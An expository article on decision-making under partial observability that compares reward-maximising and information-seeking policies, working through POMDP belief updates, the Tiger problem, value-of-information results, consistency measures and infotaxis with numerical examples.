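# Reward-maximising and information-seeking policies under partial observability: which earns more, and which is more consistent

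## Acting on a belief when the true state is hidden

Decision-making under partial observability is the problem of acting well when the true state of the world is hidden and the evidence about it is noisy. Suppose a forager is near two patches of plants, one good today and one poor, but cannot be sure from a distance which is which. It can look again, or it can walk to the patch that seems better and eat whatever is there. Looking again makes it less likely to choose the poor patch but leaves less time to eat, so the forager can lose food by looking too little or too much.

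A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and two kinds are natural for the forager. A reward-maximising policy chooses the actions that bring the most reward on average, and gathers information only when doing so increases that average. An information-seeking policy chooses actions wholly or mainly to reduce uncertainty about the patches, and obtains food as a by-product. By definition, no policy beats the reward-maximising one on average reward, provided the planner's model of the world is right and the calculation is exact. It is harder to say how much reward an information-seeking policy gives up and whether its results are steadier in return, and the answer depends a good deal on how "steadier" is defined.

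### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of such problems is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. It comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for researchers in artificial intelligence. A POMDP has these parts:

- A set of states, S. The forager's world has two: the left patch is good, or the right patch is good.
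- A set of actions, A: look, go left, go right.
- A transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Looking leaves the patches as they are.
- A set of observations, Ω, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′.
- A reward function r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

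"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in general every action both gathers information and changes the world, and the definition does not separate actions into these two kinds. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it is in a dead end.

Because the agent never sees the state, it acts on a belief, b, which gives a probability for every state based on everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent computes the belief correctly, no further detail of its history would help it predict the state or earn more reward. The latest observation alone is a poor basis for acting because many places look alike. The single most likely state is a better basis, but it leaves out how certain the agent is. An agent that is nearly sure of the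 state and one that is lost may have the same best guess, even though they should act differently.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

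Suppose the forager starts with a 50/50 belief about which patch is good, and a look points to the good patch 75% of the time. The first look favours the left patch. The probability of that result is 0.75 if left is the good patch and 0.25 if right is. Multiplying each by the starting belief of 0.5 gives 0.375 and 0.125, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives updated beliefs of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. If a second look also favours left, the same calculation gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which become 0.9 and 0.1 after dividing by their sum. If the second look favours right instead, the two results cancel and the forager is back at 50/50.

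The transition part of the formula had no effect in that example, because nothing moved. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example where it matters, a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An agent that is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although it did not choose either move to gain information.

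### Planning over beliefs

Treating the belief as the state turns the hidden-state problem into an ordinary decision problem, because the agent always knows its current belief. The immediate reward of an action becomes an average over states, weighted by the belief, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this is a real expected reward, not a reward for merely believing that the state is good, as long as the belief is computed from a correct model and so gives the true probabilities of the states.

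The best plan then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a belief through the values of the beliefs that may follow it. In the notation of Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, slightly shortened, it is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b′) ]

Here n is the number of steps left, b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o, γ is the discount factor, and V₀ is zero. With n steps left, the agent takes the action that maximises immediate reward plus discounted future value, averaging the future value over everything it might observe. A solver starts at the last step and works backwards.

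We can illustrate the equation with invented payoffs. The right choice earns the forager 10, the wrong one earns −10, and each look earns −1. A choice ends the episode, and γ is 1 for now. With one step left, looking is useless, and choosing is worth 0 at 50/50, 5 at 75/25 and 8 at 90/10. With two steps left at 50/50, looking earns −1 and leads to a 75/25 belief whatever the forager sees. Looking is therefore worth −1 + 5 = 4, while choosing blind is worth 0, so the forager should look.

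If the belief is 75/25, still with two steps left, the next look will agree with the first with probability 0.625 and contradict it with probability 0.375. Looking is therefore worth −1 + 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 0 = 4, which is less than the 5 from choosing at once. With three steps left, the same look is worth −1 + 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 4 = 5.5, so the forager should take it. The value is higher because a contradictory look, which returns the belief to 50/50, now leaves time to look again. The best action therefore depends on the horizon, the number of steps left, even when the belief and payoffs are the same.

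The discount factor γ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of what happens one step later. At γ = 0 the forager never looks, because looking earns nothing on the step it takes up. With an unlimited horizon and the same payoffs, the best policy is to choose without looking for γ below 0.2, to look exactly once for γ between 0.2 and about 0.94, and above that to keep looking until the belief reaches 90/10. A planner with a low γ can therefore seem careless while maximising exactly what its designer specified. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that γ can also be read more literally, since the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the horizon is unlimited, and it allows the best policy to stay the same from step to step instead of changing as the end approaches.

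A graph of the forager's one-step value against the probability that the left patch is good is a V, with 10 at either end and 0 in the middle. More steps raise the middle, to 4 with two steps left and towards 4.8 with an unlimited number, but it stays the lowest point. The value function is convex in general, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent in the middle of the belief space cannot fit its action to the state, so it tends to earn less. Reward-maximisers and information-seekers therefore agree on a good deal, since both do better near the ends, but they differ in how much reward they would give up to get there. A reward-maximiser would give up no more for an observation than its value of information, which is the expected extra reward from being able to act on it.

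Solving the equation exactly takes a lot of computation. A plan for n steps is a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, and another action at the end of each branch. With three actions and two observations there are 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees and over 14 million four-step trees. Exact solvers keep only the trees that are best for at least one belief, which generally leaves far fewer. For larger problems researchers use approximate solvers, many of which apply the equation only at selected beliefs. The result is a quasi-optimal policy, whose expected reward is close to the best achievable.

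### Entropy and information gain

An information-seeking planner can use the same belief, observations and discount factor, but replace the reward with a measure of what the agent knows. Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in the surveillance of an area where nobody knows in advance what will turn up. This is their reply to the objection that "acquiring information is always a means, not an end".

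The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

The logarithm to base 2 gives the entropy in bits. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two states. For a 90/10 belief, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, which add up to 0.469 bits. A 75/25 belief has 0.811 bits, and a belief that gives one state a probability of 1 has 0 bits.

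The information gain of an action is the fall in entropy that the agent expects from it. It is an expectation because the agent must choose before it knows what it will see. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) first defines the fall for a single outcome, as the entropy before minus the entropy after, and then averages over outcomes using the current model's probabilities. From 50/50, the forager's first look always lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.811, so its information gain is 0.189 bits. From 75/25, a look leaves 0.469 bits with probability 0.625 and 1 bit with probability 0.375. The average is 0.668 bits, so the gain is 0.143 bits. From 90/10, the next look gains only 0.070 bits.

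A look that contradicts the forager's belief raises its uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. Observing reduces entropy on average but not for every outcome, and the average reduction is zero only when the observation is independent of what the observer wants to know (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). The same work traces the use of this average reduction as a criterion for choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

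These figures do not depend on the payoffs. A look would bring 0.189 bits even if both patches held the same food. Even when the payoffs differ, gaining information does not guarantee more reward. With two steps left and a 75/25 belief, the second look brings 0.143 bits, but the expected reward after it, before any deduction for looking, is 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 0 = 5, the same as without the look.

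### The Tiger problem

Much of the discussion of these ideas uses the Tiger problem, a small standard example that Kaelbling and colleagues describe in full. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

Listening gives a reward of −1 and doesn't move the tiger. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong one with probability 0.15. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. Opening either door resets the problem by placing the tiger behind a random door, and what the agent hears at that moment gives no information about the tiger's new location. The problem has the same structure as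 the forager's, but a mistake loses ten times as much as a success gains.

### Mean reward and three senses of consistency

The first score for comparing policies is the mean reward rate, which is total reward divided by total time, averaged over repeated runs. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the two kinds of policy on a two-patch foraging task. Because the score divides by time, time spent looking counts against the forager even when looking has no other penalty. If every run has the same number of steps, the policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest mean rate.

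People use the word "consistency", the second score, for at least three different properties. An altered version of the forager's problem shows how they differ. In this version, the forager has a day of 12 steps, and the good patch is redrawn at random after every choice. Choices bring 10 or −10 as before, but a look now has no penalty beyond using up a step. We compare two simple fixed rules: look once and follow the result, or look three times and follow the majority.

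| | Look once | Look three times |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per day | 6 | 3 |
| Mean reward rate, looks right 75% of the time | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| Standard deviation of the rate over days | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| Mean reward rate, looks right 60% of the time | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Mean reward rate, looks right 90% of the time | 4.00 | 2.36 |
| Chance that the day ends below zero | 3.8% | 6.6% |
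| Chance of losing 20 or more in the day | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Run-to-run spread is the variation in outcome when the same policy runs repeatedly in one environment with fixed parameters. It comes from chance in what the agent observes and in how its choices turn out. Barendregt and colleagues account for it with the robustness ratio, κ, which is the mean reward rate divided by its standard deviation over repeated runs. In the example, looking three times has a higher κ than looking once because it earns about 31% less but cuts the standard deviation by about 41%.

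Across-environment spread is how much a policy's mean result varies as the parameters of the environment change. Here, the parameter is the accuracy of a look. As accuracy increases from 60% to 90%, the mean rate rises by 3.00 for the forager that looks once and by 1.62 for the one that looks three times. The forager that looks three times is less sensitive to its environment, but it also earns less at every accuracy in the table, so a small across-environment spread is not enough reason to prefer a policy.

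In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of software agents built on language models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for performance under changed ones. By that usage, κ measures a kind of consistency, despite its name. It still differs from their measure of consistent outcomes, which is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1 on their measure but would get zero on κ, because κ has the mean as its numerator.

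Which rule is more likely to produce a very bad outcome depends on how large a loss counts as very bad. Looking three times makes a day below zero more likely, because with only three choices, two mistakes are enough to cause one. But it makes a loss of 20 or more about ten times less likely. A standard deviation cannot show this, since it rises with windfalls as well as shortfalls.

For that reason Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure the width of the distribution and its lower tail separately. They measure width as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the tail as the conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the same tail measure to repeated runs of trained policies.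 Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would give a good score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

These distinctions matter in practice. Chan and colleagues trained five learning algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, 30 times each per task, and then ran every finished policy 30 times. The study compared learning algorithms, so its results are relevant to the measures but do not show whether reward-maximising or information-seeking policies do better. The two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, produced finished policies that did relatively poorly on both width and lower tail. Higher scores alone do not explain this result, because the researchers had already divided both measures by median performance, knowing that variability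 tends to grow with the size of the scores.

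## The case for maximising expected reward

A reward-maximising agent has no separate goal of knowing the state, but in many problems it still gathers information before it acts. It does so whenever the expected reward gained from the information exceeds the reward lost in gathering it. If that is right, adding a preference for information cannot increase mean reward and may lower it.

1. The score is the mean reward over repeated runs.
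2. The belief is a complete summary of the agent's history, so the best policy that chooses by belief does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history.
3. In the Bellman equation, an observation that allows better choices raises the average value of the beliefs that may follow, and whatever it costs in reward or time lowers the same sum.
4. An exact maximisation covers every policy, including every information-seeking one. If an information-seeking policy had the highest mean, the maximisation would return it.

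The third step needs the most explanation, both of why information helps such an agent at all and of when the agent should stop gathering it. Kaelbling and colleagues liken this step to a value-of-information calculation, though a more complex one. The fourth step is close to a definition.

### Free information is never worth less than nothing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility never lowers its own expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. A puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer prompted the proof, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined a bettor with two probabilities that a horse will win, one based only on its jockey and the other on much more information. He asked why the bettor should prefer the second, when each may be correct relative to its evidence.

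Good's answer compares two sums. Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts. It gives each hypothesis Hᵢ a probability P(Hᵢ), and act j brings reward uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The contribution of result k to the expected reward of act j is

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

An agent that does not look must choose one act for all results, so the most it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, so it can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second value cannot be smaller, because the agent that looks can still choose the same act every time. The two are equal only if one act is best for every result.

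Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem must open a door now but may first listen once without penalty. If it hears the tiger on the left, opening the right door contributes 0.5 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.15 × 100 = −3.25 to its expected reward, and opening the left door contributes −41.75. These values swap doors if it hears the tiger on the right. Without listening, opening either door has an expected reward of −3.25 − 41.75 = −45. With listening, the agent chooses the better door and its expected reward is −3.25 − 3.25 = −6.5. The value of information is the difference, 38.5, even though the expected reward is still negative.

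Good had several forerunners, among them Frank Ramsey, in a note unpublished in his lifetime, and the logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper. Hosiasson gave two arguments about repeated bets. She argued first that a bettor with more evidence has expected gains at least as high as one with less, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities. Her second argument, Torsell explains, is that the bettor's actual gains are at least as high, but this requires the further assumption that those probabilities match the frequencies of the events. An agent with a wrong model can therefore lose by making an observation it expected to profit from.

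Good's proof concerns a single choice. In a sequential problem the same result follows from the convexity of the value function. Suppose an action leads to belief b′ after observation o. If the agent took the action and ignored what it observed, its belief would be the average of the possible beliefs b′, weighted by their probabilities. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value of the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality:

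Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ≥ V( Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) b′ )

The left side is the future value for an agent that uses the observation, and the right side is the value for one that discards it. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) presents a planner, described below, based on this difference. Like the fall in entropy, the advantage of using the observation holds only on average.

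An observation is free only if it takes no time, doesn't reduce the reward, and doesn't disturb the thing observed. In the ordinary Tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1 and uses up a step, so the agent must decide when to stop.

### When to stop listening for the tiger

After one listen, the probability that the tiger is behind the door where the agent heard it is 0.85. Opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If a second listen agrees, the probability rises to 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.970, and opening is worth about 6.7. Listens that disagree cancel out, so the probability depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

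With a single step left, the agent should open a door only if the probability p of finding the tiger there is below 0.1. Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Is Back*, derive this threshold by comparing the expected immediate reward for opening the door, 10 − 110p, with the reward of −1 for listening. A lead of two puts p at 0.03, well below the threshold.

The best long-run policy also takes account of later doors. Kaelbling and colleagues solved for it and found that it is to listen until the lead is two and then open. When they reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five. At that accuracy, a lead of four already lowers the chance that the tiger is behind the chosen door to 7.8%, below the one-step threshold, but opening is then worth only about 1.5, compared with 5.2 at a lead of five.

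The following figures, for the 85% version, show what an agent gains and loses by insisting on a larger lead.

| Lead required before opening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the tiger | 15% | 3.0% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Expected reward from opening | −6.5 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Average number of listens | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Total per door, after paying for listens | −7.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
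| Reward per step in the long run | −3.75 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Each extra listen adds less certainty than the one before but reduces reward by the same amount. An agent that opens a door after a single listen does worse than one that never opens a door, which loses 1 per step. An agent that waits for a lead of four almost never opens the tiger's door, but it earns little more than half as much per step as one that stops at a lead of two.

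As with the forager, the time remaining changes the decision. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, listening is the best first action when two steps are left, whatever the agent believes. Suppose the agent already has a lead of two. Opening now has an expected reward of 6.7, but it also moves the tiger, so the best use of the last step is to listen, for a reward of −1 and an expected total of 5.7. If the agent listens first, it will usually reach a lead of three and open, for an expected reward of 9.4. Otherwise it falls back to a lead of one and listens again. Averaged over both outcomes, listening first has an expected total of about 6.6.

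A reward-maximiser may also listen when it learns nothing. If listening is right only half the time, it gives no information, but Koutas and colleagues show that the best policy is still to listen for ever, because losing 1 per step is better than an expected loss of 45 from a blind guess. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole game is then worth −10. By their formula, it is worth about 42 if listening is perfect, and at 85% accuracy the rule of stopping at two gives 8.5. The differences between these values show how much the information is worth over the whole game.

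### Feldbaum and probing actions

Control engineers reached the same idea while working out how to steer machines whose behaviour they did not fully know. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum called it dual control. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts, a controller has to direct the system towards its objective and also disturb it to learn how it responds. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar car might brake gently on an empty road to learn how the brakes respond, which takes a little time but makes a later stop safer.

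*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts dual control with adaptive control, an older approach that also learns from experience. Adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also accounts for future ones, so the controller can probe on purpose. Feldbaum's optimal controller needs no separate reward for learning. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step as the Bellman equation does, gives a probing action value through the better control it makes possible.

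The theory also shows that probing has no benefit in some problems. In a standard linear system with constant noise, the controller's input moves the state but does not affect how uncertain the state estimate will be. The best controller acts as though its estimate were exact, and a bonus for reducing uncertainty would be pointless. If the noise depends on the state, as when a sensor is more accurate at close range, the controller can move to where it measures well, and probing may again be worthwhile.

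*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives a rare explicit solution for systems with one input. The unknowns include how strongly the input acts on the system, which can be learned only by using the input. While data are scarce, the optimal controller adds a random component to its input so that the responses reveal more. Once it has enough data, it drops the random component and acts on its estimate. The controller guards against the worst case instead of maximising an average, so the switch from probing to acting does not depend on using expected reward.

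Such solutions are rare. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) reports that engineers have called the optimal dual controller impossible to calculate for real processes.

### Premises of the argument

The conclusion that no policy has a higher mean reward depends on conditions that often don't hold in practice, including a correct model of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as starting from a complete and correct model, but a policy that is optimal for a wrong model may do badly in the real environment.

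The planner must also maximise the quantity being scored, over the same horizon. In the Tiger table, for example, an agent should stop listening at a lead of two if the game continues with a new tiger after every door, since a third listen delays the next door. If the game ends at the first door and there is no discounting, the agent should wait for a lead of three, which earns 5.2 instead of 4.0. A planner that solved one version and played the other would lose to a more cautious rule in the single-door game or a less cautious one in the repeated game, even though its calculation was correct. A low discount factor can cause the same kind of mismatch, as in the foraging comparison by Barendregt and colleagues.

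Finally, the planning must be exact. An approximate planner may not return the policy with the highest mean reward, so an information-seeking policy could earn more. Some approximate planners ignore the value of information because they work out the best plan for each possible state as though the state were known, then average the results. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) judges a family of such planners unsuitable for the Tiger problem. If the agent can also wait without losing reward, a planner that assumes the state will be known on the next step waits forever, because it calculates that listening would only reduce its reward.

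### How hard exact planning is

Planning is fairly easy when the agent can see the state, because computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all the NP-complete problems and probably harder ones. Even after unlimited precomputation, probably no device can carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step.

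They also found that the problem is NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. Planning without feedback is therefore also hard, but probably easier than planning with it, because the planner needs only one sequence of actions rather than a separate continuation for every possible observation.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that over an infinite horizon no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy reaching a given level of reward exists, with or without discounting. Discounting does help with approximation, because rewards far in the future count for little and a planner can cut the problem off at a finite horizon, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes. Without discounting, even the approximate problem is undecidable. *Reward Objectives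 for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) extends the hardness results to a range of risk measures, so replacing expected reward with one of these does not avoid the difficulty.

These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, study problems in which the agent can guess the state from its latest observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. In the Tiger problem, the agent can guess that the tiger is where it was last heard, and this guess is right 85% of the time. The agent never learns which guesses were right, but with probability 1 − δ at least one of its last log(1/δ) ÷ ρ or so guesses was, which lets a planner summarise a long history compactly. Their algorithm finds a policy whose expected reward is within any chosen distance of the best, in a time that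 grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can be substantially faster for the whole class.

For small problems like Tiger, a designer can compute and use the reward-maximising policy. For many large problems, that policy is a standard that no available planner is certain to reach, and designers must decide how to use a limited amount of computation.

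### A planner that searches on the value of information

Laouar and colleagues note that a planner wastes computation by preparing for every observation when most would not change its actions. With |A| actions and |O| observations, there are (|A| × |O|)ᵈ histories of length d. A planner that ignores future observations considers only |A|ᵈ sequences of actions, so it can plan much further ahead with the same computation, but it cannot plan responses to future observations. Their basic measure of the value of information is the difference in expected reward between the two ways of planning.

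Their planner, VOIMCP (value of information Monte Carlo planning), makes the choice separately at each point in the plan. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current belief and concentrates on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. VOIMCP gives the search two copies of every action. After the first, the plan branches on what the agent observes, and after the second, it continues along a single branch as though the agent had seen nothing. When comparing actions, the search deducts a small percentage from the estimated value of the first copy, so the plan branches only where using the observation appears to be worth more than that percentage. The agent still uses every real observation, because it updates its belief and replans after each step.

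Ignoring observations in this way can cost reward, and the researchers proved a limit on the loss. If the tolerance (the percentage, written as a fraction) is c, the largest single reward or penalty is R and the plan covers d steps, the loss is at most

c × R ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The guarantee is loose, allowing a loss of about five times R with a tolerance of 0.02, a discount factor of 0.95 and 20 steps. A second version of the planner shrinks the tolerance as it runs more simulations, and its value estimate converges to the optimal policy's value.

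The researchers tested the planner on three problems with many possible observations. In Target Tracking, an agent follows a moving target on a 10 × 10 grid. In FieldVision RockSample, a robot collects good rocks and avoids bad ones, using a noisy sensor to tell them apart. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target among obstacles on a 7 × 11 grid, and its distance readings can take about 1.5 million values. The researchers allowed each planner 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

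VOIMCP had the highest mean discounted reward in all three problems. Its search trees were also deeper and branched less than those of the other planners that used observations, which supports the explanation that it gained by saving computation. The best tolerances were 0.03 for Target Tracking, 0.02 for RockSample and 0.01 for Laser Tag, but any value from 0.01 to 0.2 beat the other planners. Shrinking the tolerance during the search increased the reward by at most 2.5% in Target Tracking, 4.1% in RockSample and 3.4% in Laser Tag.

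One of the rival planners, I-UCB POMCP, encourages the agent to gather information by adding a bonus for observation entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next observation is. It was the weakest of the rivals. In Target Tracking and RockSample, it earned less than a planner that left future observations out of its plans.

Laouar and colleagues suggest that the bonus drew the search towards observations that varied widely but had no bearing on reward. A sensor that returned random numbers, for example, would have high observation entropy but give the agent no information. The bonus also does not reduce the computationally demanding branching, so the planner uses much of its limited search on distinctions that do not matter.

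The result counts against this bonus more than against information-seeking in general. The bonus rewards observation entropy, which can be high even when information gain is zero, as with a sensor that returns random numbers. The researchers also used the settings recommended by the bonus's inventors and tested only the planning half of a larger method. The full method had done well on other problems in its inventors' tests. VOIMCP also has a weakness. If an observation is valuable but the search is too short to reveal this, the planner may keep choosing the copy of the action that ignores the observation.

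### Equal attention to every unit of reward

All these comparisons use mean reward. The confidence intervals from each planner's 1,000 trials show how precisely the mean is known, not how much reward varies between trials. The argument for maximising expected reward also concerns only the mean, which does not determine how consistent a policy's rewards are.

In the Tiger problem, an agent that opens at a lead of two has a mean reward rate of 1.08 over 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. An agent that waits for a lead of three has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. It meets the tiger at one door in 183 instead of one in 33, and because each meeting gives a reward of −100, these rare events account for most of the variation. Waiting for a lead of three therefore lowers the mean by 9% and the standard deviation by 60%, which raises the robustness ratio from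 about 3.5 to 7.9. Opening at a lead of two is still the correct choice for maximising expected reward, because that objective assigns no value to consistency.

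## The case for maximising information

An agent that waits for a lead of three in the Tiger problem gives up some reward for extra certainty, and its results are much steadier. An information-seeking policy goes further and makes certainty the goal. Its supporters argue that designers often cannot state the reward in advance or compute the best policy, and that they may care more about avoiding a disastrous run than about the average reward. They do not claim that the policy earns a higher mean reward than exact reward-maximisation.

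When the goal is still unknown, it makes sense to collect evidence, because better evidence is at least as useful for every goal. The statistician David Blackwell developed the theory behind this in the 1950s. If one record of observations can be used to generate data with the same statistics as a second record, whatever the true state of the world, then someone with the first record can expect to do at least as well in any later decision as someone with the second. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses an approximate version of this result. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the probability of any event in the generated data is off by at most δ, then someone with the first record can expect a payoff at most δ lower than someone with the second.

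This argument is weaker when the agent cannot learn everything. In one example, the agent can read only one of two unknown binary digits, and the other is then permanently lost. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, reading either gives the agent exactly 1 bit. Entropy therefore provides no reason to prefer either digit, and the agent needs a goal to choose between them.

Maximising information also takes less computation. An agent can calculate the information gain of its next step from its current belief, without planning the rest of the run. An exact reward-maximiser has to consider every belief it might later hold. A search of 100 steps, with four possible moves and three possible observations at each, has 12¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁰⁸) such beliefs, too many to enumerate.

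The argument about disasters depends on evidence from particular tasks, mainly the search for a hidden source of odour.

### Infotaxis, step by step

In still air a smell fades smoothly with distance, so an animal or robot can find the source by moving toward the stronger smell. Turbulence breaks the smell into patches, so a moth far downwind detects only an occasional whiff and has no gradient to follow. Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007), in *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*, proposed that the searcher should instead choose the moves it expects to give the most information about where the source is.

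Their searcher moves on a grid, and the source is in one of the cells. The searcher knows how the chance of a detection depends on the distance and direction of the source, so it can update its belief after every whiff and every silence. It chooses each step as follows:

1. For a neighbouring cell, it takes from its belief the probability that the source is there. If the source is there, the search ends and the entropy falls to zero.
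2. For the case in which the source is elsewhere, it calculates the probability of no detection in that cell, of one detection, of two, and so on.
3. For each of these results it works out the updated belief, with the visited cell ruled out, and the entropy of that belief.
4. It averages all these entropies, weighted by their probabilities. The current entropy minus this average is the information gain.
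5. It repeats the calculation for the other neighbouring cells and for standing still, then takes the option with the largest gain.

In symbols, the expected change in entropy from moving to cell r is

ΔS = −P(r) S + (1 − P(r)) (ρ₀ ΔS₀ + ρ₁ ΔS₁ + …)

where S is the current entropy, P(r) is the probability that the source is in r, ρₖ is the probability of k detections there, and ΔSₖ is the change in entropy that they would cause. The first term draws the searcher towards cells that may hold the source, and the rest draws it towards cells where it would pick up clues. As Shraiman told Scientific American, in *Helping Bomb-Sniffers Make Sense of Scents*, landing on the source is itself "a very informative step". The searcher therefore reaches the source without any separate reward for doing so.

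A small invented example shows what this rule gives up and what it gains. The source is in cell A with probability 34%, or in B, C or D with probability 22% each. Every cell is one step from every other. In a fifth cell, which is empty, a sniff shows for certain whether the source is in one of A and B or in one of C and D. Visiting A has an information gain of 0.925 bits and the sniff has 0.990, so an infotactic searcher sniffs first. It then visits one of the two remaining cells, choosing the likelier if they differ, and goes to the other if the first is empty. (That last visit needs a rule of its own, because by then the searcher has nothing left to learn.)

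This search takes 2 or 3 steps, with a mean of 2.44 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The policy with the shortest mean time visits A first and then the other cells in turn. It takes 1 to 4 steps, with a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.16. The infotactic searcher is about 5% slower on average, but its standard deviation is less than half as large.

### Entropy in place of remaining time

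The example suggests that infotaxis is close to the best policy without being the same. Loisy and Eloy (2022), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, show exactly how the two are related. They treat the search as a POMDP in which every step costs 1. Let v*(b) be the expected number of steps still to go from belief b under the best policy, with the searcher's own position counted as part of the belief. The best policy chooses the action a that minimises

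Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) [1 + v*(b′)]

and infotaxis chooses the action that minimises

Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) H(b′)

The 1 is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. The only relevant difference between the rules is that infotaxis uses the entropy H where the optimal rule uses the remaining time v*. Computing H takes one pass over the cells, while computing v* requires solving the whole problem.

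The remaining time does not rise linearly with entropy. A searcher that knows where the source is has an entropy of zero whether the source is one cell away or ten, but it needs 1 step in the first case and 10 in the second. If the relationship were linear, the two rules would choose the same actions.

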